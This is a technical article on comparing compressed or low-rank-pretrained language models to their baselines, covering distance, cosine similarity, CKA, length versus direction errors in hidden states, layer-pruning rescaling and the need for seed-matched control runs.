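Safari and Hutter note that the columns of U are still orthogonal, although the factor on the right no longer has this property. Truncating Σ is the same as multiplying by P on the left, so W' is again PW. This holds for any invertible S, including ASVD's diagonal matrix. Plain truncation, ASVD and SVD-LLM's initial truncation therefore all project the output and differ only in which k directions they keep.

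SVD-LLM keeps the directions in which the outputs are largest on the calibration data, since WXXᵀWᵀ = WSSᵀWᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ. *BALF* (2025) uses this property to define an optimal method as one where compressing the weights causes no more error than truncating the layer's outputs directly.

For this kind of truncation, CKA can differ from the other two measures in only one direction. Assume that the outputs average to zero, and let λ_i be their variance along the i-th of these directions. Pooled over all positions, the squared relative distance r² is the share of variance lost, so

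1 − r² = Σ_{i≤k} λ_i / Σ_i λ_i, while CKA² = Σ_{i≤k} λ_i² / Σ_i λ_i².

Squaring the variances gives more weight to the largest ones, which truncation keeps. CKA is therefore at least √(1 − r²), so it can make the truncation look better than the distance does, but not worse. For the deleted feature, CKA is 0.99995 and √(1 − r²) is 0.995.

### Where conflicts come from

In a whole network, the layers after the first compressed one receive inexact inputs, so their outputs are projections of the wrong vectors. Odema, De Micheli and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Calibration and Truncation Error Propagation in Training-Free Low-Rank Compression for LLMs*, measured the resulting drift in Llama-3.2-3B. The squared error, as a share of the baseline's squared activations, was about 0.01 at layer 5 and 0.27 at the last layer.

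Taking square roots gives relative distances of about 0.1 and 0.52. At a relative distance of 0.52, the angle between two hidden states could be anything from 0 to 31 degrees, so the distance doesn't determine the cosine, although it did for a single layer.

Odema and colleagues reduce the drift by running the calibration text through each compressed layer before compressing the next one. With 40% of Llama-3.2-3B removed, this raised average accuracy on five tests from 48.9% to 50.4%, while the original model scored 68.1%. It made no difference on Llama-3.1-8B. *AA-SVD* (2026) also adjusts all the matrices of a transformer block together after compressing them, because small errors in separate matrices can combine into a large error at the block's output.

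Even when a layer's inputs are exact, truncation can shorten its output but lengthen the hidden state, because the output is added to the residual stream. Suppose the stream contains (0, −5) and the layer adds (12, 5), giving (12, 0). If truncation shortens the layer's output to (12, 0), the sum becomes (12, −5), and its norm rises from 12 to 13.

Nonlinear functions have a similar effect. If truncation projects an output of (3, −1) to (1, 1), and the next step replaces negative numbers with zero, the baseline and compressed vectors become (3, 0) and (1, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.71, but the compressed vector's norm is 0.47 times the baseline's.

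Some compression methods deliberately depart from the projection:

- **Rescaling.** Safari and Hutter's method changes the singular values that it keeps. In the simplest case, a single factor c multiplies all of them. The cosine stays the same, but the squared relative distance becomes sin²θ + (1 − c)² cos²θ. At an angle of 60 degrees, restoring the original norm (c = 2) raises the relative distance from 0.87 to 1.
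- **Refitting.** At high compression, SVD-LLM replaces U with the matrix that best fits the layer's new inputs. If those inputs were still exact, the formula would return the same U, so any departure from the projection comes from errors in earlier layers.
- **Weighting the outputs.** *IO-SVD* (2026) multiplies the weights by a second matrix, on the output side, that reflects how sensitive the model's predictions are to each direction. After the method undoes this step, the result is still a projection but generally not at a right angle. A slanted projection could turn (12, 5) into (17, 0), for example. The cosine is 0.92, as before, but the vector is longer than the original and the relative distance is 0.54 instead of 0.38.

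Further training can change the length and direction of activations independently. In pre-training experiments by Shivagunde and colleagues, CoLA's activations had a cosine similarity near zero with the baseline's at every layer. Fira's activations stayed close to the baseline's in direction but moved away in distance.

Distance and cosine similarity can agree closely if quantization leaves the norms nearly unchanged, even though quantization isn't a projection. Chen and colleagues found that differences in direction accounted for 88.9% to 98.7% of the squared relative distance across the depth of their quantized network.

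### Finding the cause

Four simple checks can narrow down the explanations for a set of scores.

Fitting one scale tests whether the compressed network's hidden states are just longer or shorter overall. The number that brings them closest to the baseline's is

s = Σ_i (a_i · b_i) / Σ_i ‖b_i‖².

For the doubled network, the scale factor s is 0.5, and rescaling reduces the distance to zero. When only two vectors are tripled, s is 0.4 and a mean distance of 0.4 remains after rescaling.

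Subtracting the means shows whether a good score comes from a component shared by all positions. In both cases with (10, 0) added, it lowers the mean cosine from above 0.99 to 0.

Fitting a rotation shows whether the networks differ only in their coordinates, provided the means are subtracted first. In the rotated case with (10, 0) added, the best rotation about the origin reduces the sum of squared distances only from 8 to 7.96, while centering before rotating reduces it to zero. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million adjustable parameters, so it should be fitted on some texts and tested on others.

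Probing tests only for features chosen in advance, such as whether a sentence is negated. It trains a linear classifier to predict the feature from the baseline's hidden states, then applies that classifier to the compressed model. If the classifier fails there, a new one trained on the compressed model's hidden states may still work. In that case the information remains in a different form, which later layers may not be able to use. If the new classifier also fails, compression has probably removed the feature or made it much harder to read.

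No single threshold defines a high score. In Cloos and colleagues' tests, a Procrustes score above 0.5 was enough to preserve most of the task information in one set of recordings, but another set required a score above 0.8. The labels in the table below are therefore relative to what one would expect for the type of compression. "Distance" means the mean relative distance, except in the last row.

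| Distance | Cosine | CKA | Possible explanations | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | High | High | The copy is faithful | Compare outputs as well |
| | | | A large shared mean hides a rotation | Subtract the means and recalculate the cosine |
| | | | A feature with little variance is missing | Probe for the feature |
| Large | High | High | All hidden states are longer or shorter by the same factor | Fit one scale |
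| Large | High | Low | Lengths changed by different factors at different positions | Scale every hidden state to length 1 and recalculate CKA |
| Large | Low | High | The networks use different coordinates | Subtract the means and fit a rotation |
| | | | Compression added a constant vector | Subtract each network's own mean |
| | | | There are too few positions, which inflates CKA | Use debiased CKA |
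| Small | High | Low | A large shared mean hides scrambled hidden states | Subtract the means and recalculate the cosine |
| Large | Low | Low | The networks represent the text differently | Fit a rotation, then a general linear map, and test both on new text |
| | | | The rows come from different tokens | Compare the token IDs |
| Small when pooled over positions | Low | High | A few very long vectors match and the rest don't | Calculate relative distance at each position, and leave out the longest vectors |

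## How errors of length and errors of direction affect a transformer

The squared distance between two hidden states splits into a length error and a direction error, but the split doesn't show which does more harm. A simple argument suggests that length errors are harmless, because normalization removes them before the hidden state enters any sub-layer. If so, cosine similarity would be the right measure of fidelity.

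The argument assumes that normalization removes length completely and that length affects the network in no other way. The first assumption is nearly true, but the second holds only at the very end of the network.

### When normalization removes a length error

Normalization divides a hidden state by a number that grows in proportion to it, so the length cancels. The cancellation is slightly inexact because LayerNorm and RMSNorm add a small constant to the variance and mean square, respectively, to avoid dividing by zero. In Llama-3.1-8B the constant is 0.00001. Hidden states in that model's first layer have a norm of about 0.7, so their mean square is about 0.00012, and halving one would make its normalized copy about 10% shorter. In the last layer the mean square is about 2, so the constant has no noticeable effect.

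After the last layer, the hidden state passes through one more normalization layer and then the output matrix, so multiplying the hidden state by any positive number leaves the predictions essentially unchanged. In Qwen3-1.7B, the last hidden states have a norm of about 3,000. If a compressed copy halved all of them, they would be at a distance of about 1,500 from the baseline's, but the copy would still predict the same tokens.

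A length error that arises earlier in the network can become a direction error, because later sub-layers add vectors whose size doesn't depend on the length of the hidden state. Suppose the baseline's hidden state is (3, 0) and the next sub-layer adds (0, 1), giving (3, 1). In the compressed network, the hidden state has the same direction but half the length, (1.5, 0). Normalization gives the sub-layer the same input, so it adds the same (0, 1), giving (1.5, 1). The baseline's vector is now 18.4 degrees from the first axis and the compressed network's is 33.7 degrees from it, a direction error of about 15 degrees that the next normalization layer can't remove.

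If the compressed hidden state were twice as long instead of half as long, the sum would be (6, 1) and the error only 9 degrees. Shortening a hidden state therefore does more harm than lengthening it by the same factor, at least in this example. For a stream of length r, an addition of length a at right angles to it, and a compressed stream c times as long as the baseline's, the direction error is

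|arctan(a / (c·r)) − arctan(a / r)|.

This is small when a is much smaller than r, and zero when an addition of any size points along the stream. Length errors should therefore matter most when the remaining layers add a lot relative to what the stream already contains.

### Restoring length after removing layers

Removing whole layers produces an error of length. *PRUNE & COMP* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each layer of LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B increases the average size of the features. Every layer increased it, and the largest increase, in an early layer, was more than 70%. If one of these layers is removed, the layers after it receive a residual stream vector that is too short and add vectors of the usual size to it. Using cosine similarity to choose which layers to remove doesn't prevent this, because cosine similarity doesn't measure changes in length.

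Their remedy is to multiply the hidden states by a single number α at the point where the layer was:

1. Run 128 sequences of calibration text through the model. For each feature, divide its average absolute value after the layer by its average absolute value before it. The mean of these ratios is α.
2. Remove the layer.
3. Multiply the embedding matrix by α, along with the output matrices of every attention and feed-forward block before the gap.

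The third step avoids an extra multiplication each time the model runs. Each earlier block now adds α times its usual vector, so the stream is α times as long all the way to the gap. This is harmless because everything added to the stream up to that point is scaled equally, so normalization gives the blocks the same inputs as before and they still calculate the same things.

Using a cosine criterion to remove five of LLaMA-3-8B's 32 layers raised its average perplexity on three datasets from 8.54 to 28.73. With *Prune&Comp* it was 14.56. However, the method also chooses layers differently. It removes one layer, rescales, and measures the remaining layers again before removing the next, whereas the comparison model lost all five at once. An experiment with seven layers removed separates the two changes:

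| Method | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| Remove all seven layers at once | 58.43 |
| Choose again after each removal | 38.37 |
| Rescale only | 37.39 |
| Rescale and choose again | 27.16 |

Rescaling alone cut perplexity by 36%, or by 29% when both versions chose layers one at a time. Correcting a length error therefore helps a good deal, although even the best perplexity is more than three times the original model's. The effect on question answering is smaller. With five layers removed, average accuracy rose from 65.5% to 68.4%, compared with 73.4% for the original model. In Qwen3-8B, the full method lowered accuracy from 66.8% to 64.8% when layers were chosen by perplexity.

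Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models*, scale each feature of the hidden states by its own factor. Removing nine layers of LLaMA-2-7B raised average perplexity from 11.65 to 56.10, and this scaling lowered it to 33.70. Results got much worse when they scaled the hidden states by more or less than the measured ratios.

Massive activations make these ratios unreliable because a factor that suits ordinary tokens can be badly wrong for the first token or a full stop. The full method, LinearPatch, rotates the hidden states to spread the extreme values over all features, applies the factors, and rotates back. This reduced the standard deviation of the ratios across tokens from about 2,138 to 230 and lowered perplexity further, to 30.29.

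Scaling each feature by its own factor changes direction as well as length: factors of 2 and 1 turn (1, 1) into (2, 1). The improvement from LinearPatch therefore does not isolate the effect of length, but a comparison across the two papers suggests that overall length accounts for most of it. Both start from LLaMA-3-8B with the same seven layers removed, which has a perplexity of 57.76 on WikiText-2. Rescaling all features equally lowers the perplexity to 35.38, and LinearPatch lowers it to 34.77.

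### Rotation and rescaling at equal distance

Pruning experiments can't easily compare the two kinds of error, because removing a layer changes both length and direction. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, instead disturbed the hidden states of an intact model by a fixed distance δ. They either rescaled a hidden state h without turning it, or turned it without changing its length:

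- **Rescaling** multiplies h by 1 + δ/‖h‖ or 1 − δ/‖h‖, chosen at random.
- **Rotation** turns h towards a random direction at right angles to it, by the angle θ for which cos θ = 1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²).

Their main model was Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers and uses LayerNorm. They disturbed every token position in each of layers 8 to 15, where hidden states typically have norms of 15 to 25. For a norm of 20, a displacement of 1 means a 5% change in length or a turn of 2.9 degrees, and a displacement of 5 means a 25% change in length or a turn of 14.4 degrees.

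They measured the average next-token loss on 281 sentences from Wikipedia. They also tested subject–verb agreement with 200 sentence pairs such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", counting how often the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The undisturbed model had a loss of 4.11 and an accuracy of 89.5%.

| Displacement | Loss increase, rescaling | Loss increase, rotation | Accuracy lost, rescaling | Accuracy lost, rotation |
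|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 20.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 33.5 points | 12.4 points |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 36.0 points | 22.1 points |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | – | – |

At a displacement of 1, rotation raised the loss 42.9 times as much as rescaling did (before rounding). The ratio fell to 5.4 at a displacement of 5 and 1.4 at 20, partly because the rotated model could hardly get any worse. At displacements of 10 and above, its loss was over 11, compared with 10.8 for guessing evenly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

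For subject-verb agreement, however, rescaling did more harm than rotation. At a displacement of 5, rescaling lowered accuracy by 20.4 points and rotation by only 1.6. This is surprising because the same rotation raised perplexity from about 61 to 2,600. But the test compares only two sentences, so a model that can barely predict text could still give "run" a higher probability than "runs" after "dogs". There are no accuracy figures for displacements of 1 and 2, where rescaling hardly changed the loss, so it is unclear whether small length errors also harm agreement.

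Vardhan and Teja suggest that length encodes a word's depth in the grammatical structure of the sentence. The correlation between the two is 0.14, so depth accounts for only about 2% of the variance in length. Rescaling reduced this correlation by 75%, and rotation reduced it by 11%. Some such difference was inevitable, because rescaling adds random noise to the length while rotation preserves it by design. The difference therefore doesn't show that the model uses length to match verbs with subjects.

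They also tried to repair the damage by replacing some of the disturbed model's internal values with those from a clean run. Restoring the outputs of the attention blocks undid 28.4% of the loss from rotation and 15.2% of the loss from rescaling. Restoring the outputs of the LayerNorms undid 13.7% and 29.9%, respectively. They interpret this as evidence that damage from length errors passes partly through LayerNorm. But LayerNorm gives the same output for a hidden state and a rescaled copy of it, so its output can differ only once the direction has changed too. The result therefore fits the earlier example, in which a length error turns into a direction error as later layers add to the stream.

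The error from rotation also grew faster than the error from rescaling. With a displacement of 5 at each of the eight layers, the distance from the clean run at layer 15 was 12.7 for rescaling and 35.9 for rotation. At the last layer, it was 38.9 and 123.8. Most of the relative difference arose while the disturbances were still being applied. Between layer 15 and the last layer, the two errors grew by similar factors, 3.1 for rescaling and 3.4 for rotation.

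### Why the result may not carry over to other models

Vardhan and Teja ran the loss test on other models too. At a displacement of 2, rotation did 56.8 times as much damage as rescaling in Pythia-1.4B and 32.7 times as much in OPT-1.3B. In TinyLlama-1.1B, however, rescaling did about five times as much damage as rotation. Vardhan and Teja suggest that the type of normalization causes this difference, since Pythia and OPT use LayerNorm and TinyLlama uses RMSNorm.

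They didn't test this by changing only the normalization, and TinyLlama differs from the other models in many ways. Both types of normalization remove a hidden state's length, so it isn't clear why RMSNorm would make length errors so much worse.

The hidden states of these models may simply have different lengths. A displacement of 2 changes a vector of norm 20 by 10%, but it can shrink a vector of norm 2.5 to a fifth of its length. If the norm is below 2, subtracting the displacement reverses the vector, which is no longer a pure length error. Other measurements have found much shorter hidden states in Llama models than in Pythia, so this could be part of the explanation for TinyLlama. (The same problem can arise in Pythia-410M at a displacement of 20, which would reverse a hidden state of norm 15.)

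A difference in hidden-state length could also explain why the larger Pythia model appears to depend more on direction. Its ratio of rotation damage to rescaling damage is 24.4 at a displacement of 5 and 6.0 at 10. In the smaller model, the ratio is 23.2 at a displacement of 2 and 5.4 at 5. If the larger model's hidden states were a little over twice as long, the two models would behave almost identically. Setting each displacement to a fixed share of the hidden state's norm would show whether length explains the difference.

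Disturbing eight layers in a row also makes it hard to say how much harm one error does, because each new disturbance acts on a hidden state that already contains the earlier ones. Compression also affects many layers at once, but its errors aren't random. A pruned or truncated matrix makes the same error every time it receives the same input, and the errors of different layers can reinforce or cancel one another.

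### Length and direction in steering

Research on steering gives further evidence about how the length and direction of hidden states affect a language model. Steering means adding a vector to the hidden states while the model generates text, for example to make the text more positive or less toxic. The added vector usually changes both the length and the direction of a hidden state.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, studied length (norm) and direction separately in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from hidden states. Classifiers given only the direction did almost as well as those given the full vector, while classifiers given only the length did little better than chance. For these concepts, at least, a compressed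 model that preserves the direction of hidden states should preserve the information needed to detect them.

They then steered each model at a single layer, three quarters of the way through the network. Let s be the direction of the concept, r the norm of the original hidden state, and v the direction of the part of the hidden state at right angles to s. They replaced the hidden state with

y = β · r · (γ·s + √(1 − γ²)·v),

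where γ sets the cosine with the concept direction and β sets the length. With γ at 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 divided perplexity by about 1.8. The strength of the concept in the output changed little, with scores staying within about 2.5 percentage points of each other for all values of β from 0.9 to 1.2.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer hidden state has more capacity for information other than the concept. Suppose the original hidden state is at right angles to s. By the formula, steering with γ = 0.7 and β = 1 shrinks the part unrelated to the concept to 71% of its original size. With β = 1.2 it is 86%, and with β = 1.4 it would be fully restored. Normalization removes β, so the next sub-layer's input is the same in each case. But the larger vector stays in the stream, so later layers' additions change its direction less. This explanation is consistent with the arithmetic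 of the residual stream, although the experiment doesn't test it directly.

Length mattered less when the same fixed vector was added to every hidden state, since restoring the original norms afterwards made little difference to the results. Strong steering is also a much larger disturbance than most compression, because raising a hidden state's cosine with the concept to 0.7 turns it by about 44 degrees if it starts at right angles to the concept. Length can therefore affect fluency even when direction is fixed, but these results don't measure how large a length error a compressed model can tolerate.

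### Sensitive directions

Two direction errors of the same size can have very different effects, depending on which way the hidden state turns. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, rotated hidden states near the start of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, and measured the KL divergence of its predictions. They changed only the last position of a ten-token text and kept the norm constant. For random directions, the predictions barely changed until the hidden state had turned by about 40 degrees, then changed quickly. They call the initial flat region an activation plateau.

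*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes the same pattern of slow change followed by a sharp rise. *Activation plateaus* (2025) traces this pattern to the feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Large. The experiment gradually changed one prompt's hidden state into another's. Holding the outputs of the feed-forward blocks fixed removed the plateaus, the stretches of slow change, while holding the attention outputs fixed had little effect. The plateaus also got flatter with each layer, and they remained in a version of the model without LayerNorm.

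Vardhan and Teja found damage from rotations of about 3 degrees, which seems to conflict with a plateau of 40 degrees. But the experiments used different models, and Vardhan and Teja rotated every position at eight successive layers, while the plateau experiment rotated a single position once. A compressed network is closer to Vardhan and Teja's case, so rotations below 40 degrees may still damage it.

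Heimersheim and Mendel also found that turning a hidden state towards another real one changed the predictions sooner than turning it towards a random vector with similar statistics. This suggested that the model is especially sensitive to the directions it uses to represent features. Similar reasoning led to a dispute about sparse autoencoders, which approximately rebuild each hidden state from the features they find in it.

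Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, replaced hidden states in GPT-2 small with an autoencoder's reconstructions. This produced a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as large as replacing them with random vectors at the same distance from the originals. Autoencoders tend to make vectors too short, but the harm came from errors of direction. Giving the original hidden states the norms of the reconstructions had almost no effect, and giving the reconstructions the original norms didn't help.

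One possible explanation, which Gurnee raised at the time, is that random directions are an unfair comparison because a model may hardly use many of them. Suppose the hidden states have 1,000 dimensions but the model ignores half of them. On average, half of a random error's squared length then lies in the ignored dimensions. For small errors, KL grows roughly with the square of the distance, so an error confined to the 500 useful dimensions would produce about twice the KL of a random error of the same length. An autoencoder's error could look unusually harmful only because it stays within those useful dimensions.

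Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this with a better comparison. They generated random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real hidden states, and used the difference between two of them as the direction of the error. These random errors produced a KL much closer to that of the autoencoder errors, although the match varied between layers and was closest to exact at layer 6. The autoencoder errors no longer looked pathological, and most of the original gap seems to have come from comparing them with directions that have little effect on the model's output.

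The same paper found a flaw in the earlier work on sensitive directions. Moving from a hidden state x towards another vector t means adding a multiple of t − x, which removes part of x as well as adding part of t. Directions that included −x had a larger effect than those that didn't. When Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two other vectors, the effect was almost the same whether those vectors were real or random. Heimersheim later added a note to the first report saying that the flaw might largely explain its result.

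Length probably contributes to this effect. Suppose x is (10, 0) and t is (0, 10). Moving x 10 units towards t gives (2.9, 7.1), which turns it by 67 degrees. Moving it 10 units at right angles to x gives (10, 10), which turns it by only 45 degrees. The first move turns x further because it also shortens x in its original direction.

Distance can also overstate the harm. Some autoencoders are trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of its hidden states. According to Lee and Heimersheim, reconstructions from these autoencoders are generally further from the original hidden states but have a low KL divergence. The errors lie in directions that have little effect on the output.

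Compression errors, like those of autoencoders, are systematic, so a random rotation is a poor model of them. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that a linear function of the hidden state can predict about half of an autoencoder's error vector. When a single compressed matrix receives exact inputs, its whole error is (W' − W)x, a linear function of the input x.

A more informative test is to insert the compressed network's hidden states into the baseline at one layer, run the baseline's remaining layers, and measure the KL. Repeating this with random errors of the same length and realistic covariance gives a reference value. If the compressed network's hidden states produce a much higher KL, their errors lie in unusually sensitive directions and do more harm than their distance and cosine suggest. Like any direct comparison of vectors, the test requires the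 two networks to share coordinates.

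## Models pre-trained under a rank constraint

Pruning and quantization start from the baseline's weights, but a network pre-trained under a rank constraint learns its own, so there is less reason to expect its features to line up with the baseline's. Shivagunde and colleagues applied distance, cosine similarity and linear CKA to such networks at 60, 130 and 350 million parameters, and the measures often conflict. They compared ordinary full-rank training with five methods:

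- **GaLore** keeps full-rank weights but calculates each update in a low-rank subspace, so the Adam optimizer has to store its running averages only for that subspace.
- **Fira** runs GaLore's low-rank Adam, then uses the size of its updates to scale the full gradient.
- **ReLoRA** merges its low-rank additions into the weights at intervals and starts new ones, so their sum can have a higher rank than any one of them.
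- **SLTrain** trains a low-rank product and a sparse matrix together.
- **CoLA** has a nonlinear function between its two thin matrices, so the pair can't be multiplied out into a single matrix.

All the networks are Llama-style models trained on C4, with a roughly compute-optimal number of tokens for their size. The rank was 128 for the smallest networks and 256 for the others. There was one training run per method and size.

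| Method | Perplexity, 60M | Perplexity, 130M | Perplexity, 350M | Average task score, 350M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rank | 34.12 | 25.09 | 19.43 | 42.0 |
| GaLore | 34.91 | 25.62 | 19.87 | 41.7 |
| Fira | 31.13 | 23.18 | 17.40 | 42.8 |
| CoLA | 33.47 | 25.79 | 19.58 | 43.4 |
| SLTrain | 35.71 | 26.48 | 20.64 | 42.8 |
| ReLoRA | 42.76 | 35.88 | 29.99 | 39.2 |

The last column is the plain average of the scores the paper lists for 11 tasks, which cover common sense, knowledge, reading, grammar and logic.

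The baseline looks sound. *LaX* (2025), a paper on improving low-rank training, gives full-rank perplexities of 34.06, 24.36 and 18.80 for a similar setup, at most about 3% lower than the baseline's. ReLoRA's results are harder to interpret because, according to *LOST* (2025), the method normally begins with a phase of full-rank training, which Shivagunde and colleagues left out. Its perplexity of 29.99 may be due more to the missing phase than to low-rank training.

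The choice of rank matters too. *Fira* (2024), which introduced the method of the same name, tested ranks from 4 to 128 on a 60M model. Fira stayed comparable to full-rank training even at rank 4, while GaLore got much worse at ranks 4 and 16. A comparison at only one rank per model size can't show how quickly each method moves away from the baseline as the rank decreases.

### Conflicting measures

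To compare activations, Shivagunde and colleagues ran each network and the baseline on the same 1,000 examples from C4. They summarize the results with a "stacked deviation", averaged over layers. ReLoRA has the smallest deviation at all three sizes, followed by GaLore and SLTrain, and CoLA and Fira have the largest.

CoLA and Fira have high totals for different reasons. CoLA's cosine similarity with the baseline is near 0 at every layer and training step in the 130M and 350M models, while Fira differs from the baseline mostly in distance. At the last layer of the 350M model, Fira's deviation drops to 2.49, the second lowest after ReLoRA's.

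The paper doesn't define the stacked deviation, but the name and the bar charts suggest that it is the sum of the distance, 1 − cosine and 1 − CKA. If so, the distance largely determines the ranking, because it has no upper limit, while the CKA term can't exceed 1 and the cosine term can do so only if the vectors point in opposing directions. Fira's total of 2.49 would then include a distance of at least 0.49, and probably well over 1, since its cosine term is small. Every other method except ReLoRA has a higher total.

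An example shows how distance could group Fira and CoLA together. Suppose the baseline's hidden state has a norm of 10. One network's hidden state is five times as long and 20 degrees away from it, and another's is the same length but at right angles to it. Their distances from the baseline are 40.7 and 14.1, so the better-aligned network looks much worse. Rescaling both hidden states to a norm of 10 changes the distances to 3.5 and 14.1.

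Fira's weights fit this explanation. The largest singular value of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. In the baseline it is typically between 4 and 7, but in Fira it peaks at about 30 in the 130M model and 40 in the 350M model. Matrices like these could easily produce longer hidden states, and the final normalization would remove most of the excess length, which would explain the sharp drop at the last layer. Of the low-rank methods compared this way, Fira also has the lowest loss barrier to the baseline, meaning that the loss rises least along the straight line between the two sets of weights. That would be odd for a network whose activations are among the most different from the baseline's, unless much of the difference is in their length.

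Training low-rank factors can also change the size of activations. Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (*Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining*, 2026) note that doubling one factor and halving the other leaves their product unchanged, so nothing keeps the two factors in proportion. With a standard optimizer, the largest singular value of each weight update was 10 to 30 times as large as in dense training, and the activations changed abruptly. They didn't compare activations with a full-rank baseline, but their result is another reason to distrust raw distances for factorized networks.

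The same problem could favor ReLoRA, which might come closest to the baseline only because its hidden states have small norms. When two hidden states are at right angles, the squared distance between them is the sum of their squared norms. If the baseline's norm is 10, a hidden state at right angles to it is at a distance of 10.2 if its norm is 2, and 22.4 if its norm is 20. The paper doesn't report norms, so ReLoRA having the smallest distance isn't good evidence that it is faithful to the baseline.

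The paper's statements about fidelity also conflict. According to the abstract, GaLore's activations stay closest to the baseline's, but according to the results and conclusion, ReLoRA's do. GaLore is closest in the singular values of the weight updates, and the abstract may have confused the two findings. GaLore may instead be closest in cosine similarity or CKA, which the stacked total would hide. The main text says CKA departs most from the baseline in the middle layers, but the appendix says all three measures differ most in the later layers.

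The CKA scores may also be inflated. The paper uses the uncorrected formula and defines N as the number of positions in a sequence. If it calculates CKA one sequence at a time, N could be small compared with the width of the network. With 256 positions and a width of 1,024, unrelated activations that vary equally in all directions would score about 0.80. Real activations vary in fewer directions, which reduces the inflation, but the amount could still differ between methods.

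### The missing second baseline

These scores don't measure how much of the difference comes from the rank constraint. Two full-rank networks trained from different random seeds would also differ, and the study has only one baseline per model size. Comparing each baseline with a second full-rank run would provide a reference value for that difference.

Research on separately trained networks suggests what that value would be for cosine similarity. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of Pythia-70M trained from different seeds. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than always guessing the average. McCann then fitted a single rotation R between the two copies' activations. With that rotation applied, the autoencoder's share of explained variance was within 0.025 of what it achieved on the copy it was trained on.

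The rotation was about as large as a random one. Its distance from the identity matrix I, which represents no rotation, satisfies

‖R − I‖²_F = 2d − 2 · tr(R).

For a random rotation, the trace is close to zero, so the distance is about √(2d), or 32 for Pythia-70M's width of 512. The measured distance was within 0.1% of this. By the formula, the trace is then at most about 1 in absolute value, and the average diagonal entry of R at most about 0.002. That average is also the expected dot product between a random unit vector and its rotated copy, so two runs of the same model should have a cosine similarity near 0, provided their activations don't favour a few directions too strongly.

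CoLA's cosine of about 0 is thus no worse than expected from a second full-rank run. It shows that the two networks use different coordinates, but it is little evidence of whether they have learned different things. Fitting a rotation before computing the cosine would help distinguish a difference in coordinates from a difference in what the networks have learned.

A rotation may not explain all of the difference between two models' hidden states, though. Sweeney found that even the best rotation between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 predicted only a small part of the variance in their hidden states, although those models differ in more than their random seed. McCann's autoencoder test is also less strict than matching hidden states position by position, because it shows only that the rotated vectors resemble the other model's closely enough for the autoencoder to reconstruct them.

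Fira's alignment needs a different explanation, because a network with unrelated coordinates would also score near 0. The simplest is that Fira and the baseline started from the same random weights. Their shared architecture would make this easy, but the paper doesn't say whether the runs shared their initialization. One hint is that CoLA's cosine is near 0 even at the embedding output, although CoLA replaces the linear layers and not the embedding table. If its table had started with the same values as the baseline's, some alignment should have remained there early in training. So CoLA probably started from different random weights than the baseline, and Fira from the same ones.

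If so, some of the networks compared by cosine score were more likely than others to align with the baseline. Some of Fira's alignment could also come from a large mean vector that it shares with the baseline. Starting from the same weights might not be enough to align two networks, since McCann reports that rotations also separate checkpoints of a single run.

The missing control also affects the finding that activations move further from the baseline as training continues. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between the predictions of models that differed only in their seed. The predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again, faster in larger models and not at all in the smaller ones. If hidden states behave similarly, two small full-rank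 networks could also drift apart during training.

Other studies show how useful such a control can be. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares how much attention different models give to each token in a text. Agreement is 0.97 between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, and 0.82 between Pythia models of the same size with different seeds. It is 0.76 between models from different labs with different data and tokenizers. On this scale, a score of 0.82 for a low-rank network would be unremarkable. (The texts used for the seed comparison were longer, so the figures aren't exactly comparable.)

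In *Logic Before Language* (2026), the grid of CKA scores between a model's own layers was much more stable, with a correlation above 0.99 across three seeds of each model. This suggests that comparing these grids could detect a change caused by the rank constraint even if the models' activations use different coordinates. It doesn't supply the missing reference value, because two networks can have similar grids without having similar activations at corresponding layers.

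A control would need only three more training runs, one full-rank run at each model size. By comparison, *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. Ideally there would also be a full-rank run with a different optimizer or learning rate, because the five methods used the hyperparameters from their original papers. GaLore and Fira don't restrict the rank of the weights, so some of their difference from the baseline may come from how they update the weights.

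### Resemblance and performance

Shivagunde and colleagues' results show that a model more similar to the baseline can have a higher loss than a less similar one. At 350M parameters, ReLoRA is closest to the baseline by their summary measure, but its average next-token loss is 0.43 nats higher than the baseline's. Fira has one of the largest deviations, and its loss is 0.11 nats lower than the baseline's.

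Lower perplexity doesn't always mean better task performance. Fira has the lowest perplexity at 350M but also the lowest score on BLiMP, a test of grammar (76.2%, compared with 79.5% for the baseline). CoLA has the highest average task score, although its perplexity is slightly higher than the baseline's.

The study also measured how activation similarity relates to downstream performance, meaning the average score on the 11 tasks. It used five checkpoints from each of the six training runs at each size, or 30 per size. The table gives rank correlations with the average score:

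| Measure, averaged over layers | 60M | 130M | 350M |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA with the baseline | −0.62 | −0.42 | −0.78 |
| Distance from the baseline | +0.66 | +0.62 | +0.55 |

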